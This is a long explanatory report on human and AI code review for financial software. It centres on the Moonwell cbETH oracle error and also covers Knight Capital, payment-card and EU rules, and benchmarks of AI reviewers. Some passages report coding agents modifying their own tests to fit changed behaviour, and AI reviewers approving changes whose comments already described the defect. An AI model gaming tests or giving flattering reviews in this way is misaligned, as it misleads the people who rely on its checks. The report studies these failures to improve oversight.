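Moonwell is a lending service that runs on blockchains. Customers deposit one digital currency as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the loan in exchange for collateral. This is called liquidation, and bots compete to do it. Moonwell gets its prices from an oracle, a program that supplies outside data to a blockchain.

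One kind of collateral was cbETH, a token from the exchange Coinbase. It stands for ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, that its owner has locked up to earn rewards. Because the rewards accumulate, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH. On 15 February 2026, a change to Moonwell's oracles took effect, and the price of cbETH dropped to $1.12. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes the cause from Moonwell's own report: "The oracle used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate." The two calculations are:

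```text
Wrong:  cbETH/ETH            =  1.12            read as $1.12
Right:  cbETH/ETH × ETH/USD  =  1.12 × $1,964   = about $2,200
```

(The ether price of $1,964 follows from the other two figures.)

The feed correctly reported how many ether one cbETH was worth, but Moonwell's lending program treated the number as dollars. To see the fault, a reviewer had to know which unit the feed reports, which unit the lending program expects, and whether anything between them converts one to the other. ChainSecurity's *Euler*, an audit of another lender's price code, describes such a converter, an adapter that prices tokens that have no direct feed by chaining two feeds through an intermediate token. A reviewer used to that design could easily assume that Moonwell had a converter too.

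Blockchain programs usually store prices as whole numbers with an agreed number of decimal places. If one feed uses 18 places and the other uses eight, the program has to rescale the result after multiplying the two prices, or the final price will be wrong by a factor of billions.

#### Who lost what

Suppose a customer had deposited ten cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. At the wrong price the collateral was worth $11.20, so a bot could repay about $11 of the loan and take all ten tokens. The customer would keep the $10,000 but lose the $22,000 of collateral, a net loss of $12,000. Moonwell would be owed nearly $10,000 by a customer with no reason to repay it.

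Other people used the wrong price to borrow cbETH. If the service lent up to 80% of the value of collateral, a borrower could put up $100 of another currency and take out 71 cbETH, worth about $156,000.

Bots seized 1,096 cbETH, according to CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026). At $2,200 each, these were worth about $2.4 million. Unpaid loans came to $1.78 million, of which $1.03 million was in cbETH. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) reports net losses of about $2.68 million for roughly 181 borrowers. That is more than the seized cbETH was worth, so it probably includes other losses. Adding it to the unpaid loans could count some money twice. Moonwell proposed to pay the borrowers about $310,000 at once and the rest over 12 months out of future income, according to the crypto exchange MEXC. The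 bots kept what they had taken, since they had followed the service's rules.

#### What the checks did

The change was pull request 578 in Moonwell's public code, which switched the remaining markets to a new kind of price feed. A Moonwell developer submitted it, and a line in the commit message named Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous but detailed account, describes what happened at each stage:

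| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated review by GitHub Copilot | Four comments on the four changed files, none about the missing multiplication |
| Human review | Approved |
| Automated tests | Checked that each price was above zero |
| Vote by holders of Moonwell's tokens | 99.1% in favor |
| Monitoring after release | Found the error within four minutes |

Rekt does not name the human reviewers or describe how closely they read the change. The voters hardly count as reviewers, because few people who vote on a routine upgrade will read its code.

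Moonwell's risk manager responded in just four minutes, cutting the cbETH borrowing limit to almost nothing. This stopped the second group, but liquidations continued because the faulty price stayed in place for another five days. Correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period, which services like Moonwell impose so that customers can inspect a change, and leave if they dislike it, before it takes effect.

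### How far AI was to blame

The security auditor Pashov drew attention to the co-author line, and many people took the loss as proof of what happens when a model writes financial code. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry with a model-written summary in a public database of AI incidents, treats Claude's part in the code as established.

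Rekt asserts that the AI made the error, but its list of Claude's contributions doesn't include choosing the price feed. According to the list, Claude fixed the handling of signed numbers, avoided installing a shared oracle twice, removed an unused import and tightened a test to catch negative prices. A co-author line shows that a model took part in a change, but not which lines it wrote or who decided what they should do. The developer may have chosen the feed, or Claude may have done so in an earlier session.

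Pashov later softened the criticism. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the auditor accepted that even senior developers could have made this mistake and blamed a lack of rigorous testing. Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy agreed about the testing. He also gave the pull request to Claude and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why it made the ether rate wrong. This prompt gave Claude far more information than Braz and colleagues' warning gave their reviewers, so even a perfect answer wouldn't show that Claude would have caught the fault in an ordinary review.

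Patrick Collins, of the security firm Cyfrin, argued instead that "AI is really good at convincing you that your code is good." Claude's edits do look like a careful programmer's work. A test that rejects negative prices suggests that somebody has thought about incorrect prices, much as the libcurl line in the payment kits suggested that somebody had thought about certificates. The edits could have reassured a reviewer, but nobody has reported what the reviewers at Moonwell thought.

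The volume of changes may also have mattered. Protos reports that people noticed more than 1,000 commits on the developer's GitHub profile in the previous week, or over 140 a day. Nobody can check that many changes carefully, though many may have been tiny.

So AI took part in the change and missed the fault, as did Copilot and the human reviewers. Whether AI introduced the fault is unknown, but this makes little difference to a reviewer because the missing multiplication looks the same either way.

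### What a price test can catch

The test in the pull request and a stricter one might look like this, where `reference` is a price from an independent source:

```python
assert price > 0                                    # 1.12 passes
assert 0.9 * reference < price < 1.1 * reference    # 1.12 fails
```

Someone can write the second test without knowing what the feed reports, because it requires only a rough price for cbETH, which anyone could have looked up that morning. Moonwell also had a strong reason to have such a test, because in November 2025 its oracle had valued one token at about 1.65 million ether, and the service lost $3.7 million. Protos links that failure to the effects of a hack at another service, Balancer. The cause was different, but any reasonable upper limit would have rejected the price.

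Ohtamaa pointed out that the live system had no such check either. Adding one there is harder than adding it to the tests, because prices sometimes do collapse. If the program treats a real crash as an error and pauses liquidations, the service may end up with loans worth more than their collateral.

A limit of 10% also misses smaller errors that can cost more. In March 2026, an oracle at Aave, a much larger lender, priced a token about 2.85% too low and set off around $26 million of liquidations (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*). A customer with $100,000 of collateral and a borrowing limit of 95% can borrow up to $95,000, so a $94,000 loan is within the limit. If the oracle prices the collateral 2.85% too low, the limit falls to about $92,300 and the bots can liquidate. The Aave error came from a ratio and a timestamp that did not match, so to catch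 it a reviewer had to know how that oracle used the two together.

Code that reads a market price correctly can still be exploited if someone manipulates that price. *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) reports that an attacker took almost $9 million from Moonwell in August 2026 by manipulating the price of another token. After confirming the units, a reviewer therefore still has to consider how much it would cost someone to move the price.

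In many of these cases the mistake is in a setting rather than the program's logic. KelpDAO, another blockchain service, lost $292 million although it had paid for security audits. Runtime Verification, a company that checks such software, traces the weakness to a setting that required only one outside verifier, and says a code audit would not have examined it. OpenZeppelin, another security firm, argues for supplementing audits with checks on how a service connects to its oracles and bridges. A team could do part of this in ordinary code review by keeping settings in the same repository as the code and requiring a unit label on each price feed. A reviewer would then see "ETH per cbETH" next to a field that takes dollars.

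### Knight Capital's missing second check

The best-documented failure of this kind happened long before AI models could write trading software. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes the fault in detail in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

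Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. To join a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, its developers added code that they meant to replace an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. In simplified form, the two versions were:

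```python
# New version, on seven servers
if order.flag:
    send_to_new_scheme(order)

# Old version, still on the eighth
if order.flag:
    power_peg(order)
```

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new version on its eight servers in stages over several days, but a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

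Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When orders with the flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending new orders even after the customers' orders had been filled. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, about 19,000 for each, and left Knight with billions of dollars' worth of positions that it did not want.

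Knight's engineers then made the problem worse. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. This restored the previous version, which contained the fault, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Code review would not have caught the installation error, because the new code did what it should but was missing from one server. A reviewer who knew about Power Peg could still have asked for a new flag, since reusing an old one is safe only if every copy of the old code is gone. The eighth server would probably have ignored a new flag.

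Several automatic checks could also have limited the loss, even if nobody knew about Power Peg. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit did not stop trading. Before the market opened, a system at Knight also sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

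Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013). The case was based on a rule that requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of their market access. The rule applies to the broker's controls, so a firm would have the same duty if a coding agent had written its router.

### Who counts as the author under the payment-card rules

Companies that handle card payments have to follow the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, or PCI DSS, which the card industry writes. The PCI Security Standards Council published the current version, 4.0.1, in 2024. It was still in force in June 2026, when the council invited comments on it, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

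Requirement 6.2.3.1, reproduced in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, covers human code review. Reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" and must know both code-review techniques and secure coding. Management must also review and approve the change before release. A manager here is someone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a change needs three people.

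The requirement, like the aviation standard DO-178C, does not specify who counts as the author when a model wrote the code. If the model is the author, the developer who prompted it can serve as the independent reviewer. The manager's approval would add little, because its stated purpose is to confirm that a review took place, and the manager does not have to know how to program.

Here too, the cautious approach is to treat the developer as the author and have a second qualified person read the change. A developer who told an agent to "add yen prices" without considering the yen's smallest unit can miss the agent's mistakes in handling it. A reviewer who has the model rewrite part of the change during review has also helped to write it, so someone else should check the new lines. A company can avoid arguments with its assessor by recording who prompted the model and barring that person from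 approving the result.

A larger gap is that requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only when a company reviews code manually. The wider requirement, 6.2.3, allows manual review, automated review or both, according to WithPCI. A company that replaced all its human reviewers with an AI system would no longer have to meet 6.2.3.1, but it would still have to show that its reviews look for known and emerging vulnerabilities and that someone corrects them before release.

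The standard also barely covers knowledge of particular libraries. Its guidance recommends giving reviewers small amounts of code, watching their workload and assigning them applications they know, which fits the research on review. But this guidance is optional, and the binding requirements cover only secure coding and review skills. The standard is meant to protect card data, so a reviewer could meet every requirement and still approve the code that charges ¥300,000 for a book.

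### European rules and supervisors

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies since January 2025. Article 16 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which contains DORA's detailed technical standards, requires companies to test and approve systems before use and after maintenance, with more testing for more critical systems. The testing procedure must include source-code reviews that cover both static testing and dynamic testing, which runs the code. Companies must analyse the vulnerabilities and anomalies they find, plan how to deal with them and follow the plan through. Where feasible, they must test code from suppliers and open-source projects in the same way before it goes live.

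That last duty covers the libraries that AI-generated code calls, which PCI DSS reviewers might treat as someone else's responsibility. However, Article 16 describes source-code review in terms of testing and does not clearly require a person to read each change, so a bank could argue that scanners and automated tests satisfy it.

Article 17, on changes to systems, is more useful for deciding who may approve a model's code. It requires the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request or carry it out. A developer who prompts an agent has requested the change, so someone else has to approve it, regardless of whether the developer or the model counts as the author. Because the article refers to functions rather than individuals, each company decides how separate the requester and approver must be. An independent approver may still not know the library.

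Financial supervisors have so far mostly applied existing rules to AI rather than writing separate ones for generated code. In 2025 FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reminded firms that its rules are technology-neutral and still apply when they use generative AI. In December of that year Germany's supervisor, BaFin, published non-binding guidance on managing the technology risks of AI under DORA. This approach leaves firms responsible for faulty code that a model writes, but it doesn't help their reviewers with the questions that mattered at Moonwell, such as which unit a price feed uses and who has checked it.

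## What AI reviewers, tests and proofs can take over from people

Human reviewers miss many faults, and at some companies only the author looks at a large share of the changes. AI systems and automatic checks could do some of the reviewing. Researchers and developers disagree about how much of it people can safely hand over.

### The case against mandatory human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that requiring human approval for all agent-written code can't last. The review queue grows as fast as the agents write, and reviewers under pressure approve whatever looks right, so the company waits for reviews that give it little assurance. Monperrus proposes having a separate agent review each change and call in a person only when that agent is unsure or the change is risky.

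Agents also have practical advantages as reviewers. A person usually reads the changed lines, while an agent can also read the rest of the code, its history and its tests, then write a fix and run it. Agents don't get tired after reviewing many changes in a day.

Evidence on whether human review lasts is mixed. The company that doubled its output fits the prediction, since nearly all its extra pull requests were approved without comment or had no human review. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in a sample of GitHub projects. More than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the normal level for human-written ones. Many of the reviews were not independent, though. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who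 examined the code was the developer who had prompted the agent. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%.

Monperrus has less evidence that agents review code as well as people do, and relies mainly on code-writing benchmarks and studies of older AI reviewers. In a longer draft, Monperrus concedes that without a controlled comparison, claims that agents are better or worse than human reviewers rest on indirect evidence.

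The paper also keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code that a named person must answer for. These categories cover much security, infrastructure and financial software, so the disagreement about safety-critical code is narrower than the paper's title suggests and is mostly about how to identify high-risk changes.

### Responsibility and intent

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, agrees that people can no longer read every line but wants a person to own each decision to merge, because a company can't call a model during an outage or hold it responsible for one. A model reviewing code also rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down. Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, similarly accepts that agents have replaced the person who reads line by line, but not the review itself. Developers surveyed in *Quo Vadis, Code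 Review?* (2025) expected human oversight to continue, partly because of legal liability.

Monperrus replies that companies already let tests and scanners block a release without naming a person responsible for every result, and that they could govern AI reviewers the same way. This is a good answer to part of the objection, because a broker is liable for its trading software whether or not anyone read the latest change.

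A named approver may also have checked very little. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding tools with the contracts their users accept. The contract for one tool, Cursor, makes the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, while the documentation describes a product that can evaluate a change and record the approval itself. Farrag and Saber found no documented feature in any of the four tools that would record whether the user had done the required check. A person can therefore be responsible for changes without reading every one, but a company that names an approver should choose someone with enough knowledge and time to refuse a change.

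Deciding what code should do is harder to delegate. A reviewer of Moonwell's new code could not have known that its price had to be in dollars without knowing what the lending program expected. But people can specify what the code should do before it is written. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. Chen writes detailed plans, and an automatic gate checks the agents' work before it is merged. Chen works alone and has no old system to maintain, so the example is weak evidence of what would work at a bank. Still, it shows that people can put their judgement into the plan if something else can check the code against it.

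### How AI reviewers work

Early AI reviewers received only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. Current ones are usually agents. They read the description of the change, search the project for the functions it calls, sometimes run code to check a suspected problem, and then write comments in order of importance. An agent reviewing the shop's exchange-rate code could open the source of the Requests library and see that it sets no time limit, or start a server that never responds and see the program hang.

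*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI runs on all its own pull requests. Giving GPT-5 access to the whole project and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), however, all eight models tested reviewed worse as the researchers added more of the surrounding code to the prompt. The results may differ because those models received a fixed block of text, while an agent like OpenAI's reviewer can look up what it needs.

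OpenAI deliberately accepted that its reviewer would miss some faults so that it would raise fewer false alarms, since developers ignore a tool that is often wrong. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment roughly like this:

```text
value = chance it is right × cost it saves
        − cost of checking it
        − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose an AI reviewer's comment takes ten minutes to check, is 80% likely to be right, and wastes another 20 minutes if it is wrong. If it points out a fault that would waste five hours, checking it saves an average of 240 − 10 − 4 = 226 minutes. If it points out a typo that would waste two minutes, checking it loses about 12 minutes on average. By the same formula, a bank should accept many more false alarms than a small website, because a missed fault in its payment code could cost millions. OpenAI lets teams adjust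 the balance between false alarms and missed faults with written instructions.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that its coding agent, Codex, had written entirely. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Authors can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, so these rates don't measure how often the reviewer was right. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

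Models have improved since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed. Nobody told the reviewers that there was a bug. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug within its first five comments on 71.9% of the pull requests. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so on 47.7%.

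The researchers split the bugs by when people had noticed them. The best AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs that people noticed only after the change was merged, and missed about a fifth of those that human reviewers had caught beforehand. An AI reviewer could therefore have stopped many bugs that people missed, but replacing the human reviewers would have let others through. The two rates can't show whether AI or people are better overall, because the researchers grouped the bugs by whether human reviewers had caught them.

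Results fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project. Some failures came from misunderstanding how an outside library behaves and others from trusting a misleading description of the change. The benchmark did not measure false alarms.

Results depend heavily on the benchmark. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older and smaller models, including GPT-5.2, on 174 pull requests, and the best systems found only about a third of the known defects. AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found just 8.1% of the defects. A team that judges its AI reviewer by how helpful the comments seem could easily overlook a low detection rate.

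#### Reviews that described the defect and approved the code

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured how often three Claude 5.5 models missed faults and raised false alarms when reviewing 90 code changes. Agents had written the changes to fix reported problems in Django, a Python library for building websites. All 90 had passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a comparison with the official fix. The models could read the problem report, search the project and run code. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

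| Model | Wrong changes approved (low / medium / high effort) | Correct changes rejected (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six changes that pass Django's ordinary tests would fail the stricter ones. Out of 1,000 such changes, Opus at medium effort would approve about 79 of the 167 wrong ones and reject about 48 of the 833 correct ones. This would usefully raise the share of correct changes among those approved from 83% to 91%, but about 9% of approved changes would still be wrong.

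The models approved wrong changes 290 times in all, and in 111 of those reviews the comments described the defect that made the change wrong. Their instructions were to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or an important functional defect, so they may have treated these defects as unimportant.

They may often have been right. Shen and colleagues used a model to check the problem reports, and it classified 32 of the 55 wrong changes as having failed a test of behavior the report may not have required. It classified the tested behavior as clearly required in only six cases, and Opus at medium or high effort approved one of those six. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, and no person checked the model's classifications.

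A company that uses only the verdict would discard those 111 warnings. A person who read them would already have the defect pointed out and would only have to decide whether it mattered, which requires knowing what the software is for.

### Conventions that are not in the code

Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments in March 2026 to see which faults AI reviewers miss when nobody tells them what the code should do. Each experiment used five short Python functions, each with one planted fault, and each model reviewed every function five times.

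The first five faults were textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early or a wrong rule for leap years. Claude found all of them every time. The next five broke the conventions of a particular field. Claude found three of these every time and another in four out of five reviews, but never found the fault in a function that estimates interest rates for bonds.

That function estimates the rate for a loan period that falls between two periods with known rates. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the known rates, while log-linear interpolation draws it between their logarithms. Halfway between 2% and 4%, the linear answer is 3%, and the log-linear answer, applied to the rates themselves, is about 2.83%. On $100 million, the difference is about $170,000 a year. The function used the linear method where Zietsman says the market uses the log-linear one. In all five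 reviews, Claude marked the calculation as correct and raised a different concern, about whether the data was in order. Firms use several interpolation methods, so even a bond expert would need to know which one this program was supposed to use.

In the last experiment, four AI reviewers examined five other functions. One function broke a rule in US medical coding about which codes can be the main diagnosis, and the reviewers missed this in all 20 reviews. For a function about aircraft fuel reserves, Claude stated the wrong values as the official rule in all five of its reviews, while Gemini found the fault every time.

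These experiments covered only 15 functions, and Zietsman chose the faults to test this idea, so the results don't establish a general detection rate. Newer models may recognize conventions that the March models missed, but no model can have learned a rule that exists only inside one company. AI reviewers are therefore likely to be most useful for contracts that many people have written about, such as the missing time limit in Requests, and least useful for a company's own libraries and agreements.

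Writing the convention down helps an AI reviewer check code against it. In an early run of the second experiment, the comments describing each function stated the convention, so Claude could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove those comments to test what the model knew by itself. Zietsman also cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which a company's developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when human-written specifications guided the reviewer. This suggests that the reviewer's comments became more relevant, though adoption doesn't measure how many defects it detected.

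### When the author and reviewer share an error

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Requests times out after 30 seconds by default. It writes the shop's code without a time limit, and a reviewer based on the same model approves it. If the model also writes the tests, they are unlikely to include a server that never answers. The code then passes both review and testing because both depend on the same error.

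If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss 9%. If they always miss the same faults, together they will still miss 30%. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude (ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts). A fresh session of Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, or 56.7%, while two sessions of Claude together found 42.7%. Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed the other 65. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed only about 54, so they tended to miss the same errors, perhaps because some errors are hard for any reviewer to find.

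Using a different model therefore helped, but this may be because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as one by each model. Song also warns that nobody checked the accuracy of the program that matched the comments to the planted errors. Song cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that, on one set of benchmarks, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common.

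Osmani sees more promise in combining different tools. In a trial Osmani describes, an engineer ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests, and 93.4% of the places they flagged were flagged by only one of the four. But tools can also disagree because they raise different false alarms, so this figure doesn't show how many more real faults the combination found.

OpenAI's reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as its coding agent, Codex, found a smaller share of known issues in Codex's code than in human-written code. The reviewer may share Codex's blind spots, or the faults that remain in Codex's code may be harder to find. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a better test, which would plant known faults in realistic changes and compare reviewers that use the same model as the coding agent, a related model and an unrelated one.

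A different model also can't supply information that none of the models have, as with the medical coding rule, but a person can put that information in a test or a written rule.

### Library contracts that tests and static analysis can check

Finster, in *Is Code Review Dead?*, argues that nobody should pay an AI agent to enforce fixed rules, because ordinary tools do it at a much lower cost, and that tests should check business logic. Many library contracts fit this advice:

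| Library behavior | Automatic check | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Requests waits forever without a time limit | A static rule rejects calls that don't set `timeout` | How long to wait |
| Java's `Cipher` holds back data until the program calls `doFinal()` | A tool checks the order of calls, or a test decrypts the data and compares it with the original | Which orders are valid |
| libcurl's name check can be off | A test presents a genuine certificate for the wrong name | Whether any exception is acceptable |
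| Trio cancels the other tasks when one fails | A test makes one request fail while the others are still waiting | Whether to keep the remaining rates |
| `ask_bank` waits while the program holds a lock | A load test sends many visitors at once | How much traffic to expect |
| A price feed reports ether, not dollars | A test compares the price with an independent source | How large a difference to allow |

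Bandit, a free security scanner for Python, includes the rule about Requests. One person had to understand the contract to write the rule, which can now check every change in every project that uses the scanner. However, the rule doesn't catch a developer who writes `timeout=5000`, which means 5,000 seconds, when they intended five.

A test can check what the program actually does when the bank is silent:

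```python
def test_silent_bank():
    with silent_server() as address:    # accepts the call, never answers
        with pytest.raises(requests.Timeout):
            get_rate(address)
```

Without a time limit in `get_rate`, this test would never finish, so the program that runs the tests needs a limit of its own.

In Zietsman's experiments, tests written in advance caught all 15 planted faults, including those that every AI reviewer missed. The comparison favours the tests because their author already knew the faults. It shows that a test can preserve what someone already knows, but not that a team would think to write the right test.

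Coding agents can also weaken this protection, because they may modify their own tests (*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, 2026). An agent that changes a program's behavior may also change the test to expect the new behavior, so Osmani advises reviewers to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code. Osmani also recommends mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately breaks the code to see whether any test fails. If the tool deletes `timeout=5` and every test still passes, no test checks the time limit.

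### What a proof leaves for people to judge

A test checks particular cases, while a machine-checked proof covers every case its specification describes. A computer checks each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. But a proof about code that calls a library also needs a precise statement of what each function in that library can do.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the shop's program always either updates the exchange rate or reports a failure. The result depends on how the model describes `requests.get`:

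| Model of `requests.get` without a time limit | Result |
|---|---|
| It always returns a response or raises an error | The proof succeeds, but the real program can hang |
| It may also never return | The proof fails and exposes the missing time limit |

The computer can confirm that the proof follows from the model, but someone who knows Requests has to notice that the first model is wrong.

The same problem arises in software that people use every day. Amazon checks some of the C code behind its cloud services with a tool called CBMC, which examines every possible run of a piece of code within set limits. Programs in C request memory by calling the library function `malloc`, which returns a null pointer, meaning no address, if it can't provide any:

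```c
char *buffer = malloc(100);
buffer[0] = 'A';
```

CBMC replaces `malloc` with a model, and its settings determine whether this modeled `malloc` can fail. If code writes to newly allocated memory without checking that the allocation succeeded, CBMC reports a possible write to an invalid address only when the settings allow `malloc` to fail. A reviewer who sees only that the proof passed can't tell whether it assumed that `malloc` always succeeds.

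Code that calls a proven library still has to meet the library's conditions. Since version 3.12, Python has used code from HACL*, a library of machine-checked encryption software, to compute several kinds of hash. The function that adds data to a SHA-256 hash takes the length as a 32-bit number, so it can accept about 4 gigabytes per call. Python's developers wrote ordinary C code, outside the proof, that splits longer data into pieces. If they had passed the full length of a larger file, C would have silently reduced it to fit 32 bits, and the function would have worked as proved but hashed only part of the file.

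People must also judge the specification. A proof that Moonwell's oracle always returns exactly what its feed reports would not have stopped it from pricing cbETH at $1.12. A useful specification would require a price in dollars and state the unit of each feed. A specification is often shorter and more stable than the code, so reading it can be a better use of an expert's time. AI can make proofs easier to write, but if it also writes the specification and the library model, someone with the relevant knowledge has to review both.

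### Making human knowledge go further

#### Safe wrappers and approved libraries

A wrapper is a small function that calls a library correctly, so that other code doesn't have to. The shop could write one for Requests:

```python
def fetch_json(address, timeout=5):
    response = requests.get(address, timeout=timeout)
    response.raise_for_status()         # an error page becomes an error
    return response.json()
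```

An expert can review these few lines thoroughly. They might point out that `timeout` limits the wait for a connection and each gap between pieces of data, not the total time. A server that sends one byte every four seconds could therefore occupy the program for hours. Once the team has dealt with that, a static rule can reject any direct call to `requests.get` outside the wrapper. People and agents then have to use the wrapper, and reviewers no longer need to check the time limit in each change.

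Google does something similar against attacks that insert malicious code into web pages. Its libraries accept only types of text that are safe by construction, and security specialists review the few places where programmers bypass those types. libcurl's developers eventually protected callers within the library. But a mistake in a shared wrapper affects every caller, so the wrapper needs more careful review than ordinary code.

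A short list of approved libraries reduces the number of contracts that reviewers have to learn. If the shop's agents choose freely between three Python libraries for fetching web pages, reviewers have to remember three sets of defaults and errors. If the shop allows only Requests, two developers can learn it well and check each other's work. The list needs an owner who can approve exceptions and remove outdated libraries. The case for such lists rests more on this reasoning than on measured results. The closest measured result is for a different approach, showing people knowledge where they need it. Developers fixed more bugs when eMoose highlighted the relevant warnings at each call.

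#### Matching review to risk

Osmani suggests that a change to a minor setting may need only an automatic check and a quick look, while a change to payments should get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a review by a person who owns that system. Agarwal and colleagues collected accounts suggesting that such a policy shortens waiting times and that requiring human approval for every change lengthens them. These are practitioners' opinions, and the researchers present them as claims to test. Meta's RADAR provides the best measured results, but only for changes that Meta had chosen for their low risk.

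A dangerous edit can look harmless, so a company can also assign reviewers based on which functions a change uses. A rule could send any change that mentions `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` to someone who knows libcurl. PayPal's two-word repair would then have gone to someone with a good chance of spotting the error.

#### Authors who must explain their change

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 37.9% of reviewers described having to reconstruct missing intent or context when reviewing AI-written changes. Some now ask submitters to confirm that they understand the change and will maintain it. Osmani would refuse to review a change until its author has stated its purpose, kept it to a readable size and shown that it works.

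An explanation can be misleading, especially if a model wrote it. The Cisco study also did not establish whether authors' notes improve the code or make reviewers less careful.

Asking for a demonstration avoids some of these problems. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes the developer Simon Willison, who says programmers need to deliver code together with proof that it works. For the exchange-rate change, the reviewer could ask for a test that shows what happens when the bank accepts the connection but sends nothing. Even if the author uses a model to write it, the test will fail or hang if the time limit is missing, and the team can run it on every later change.
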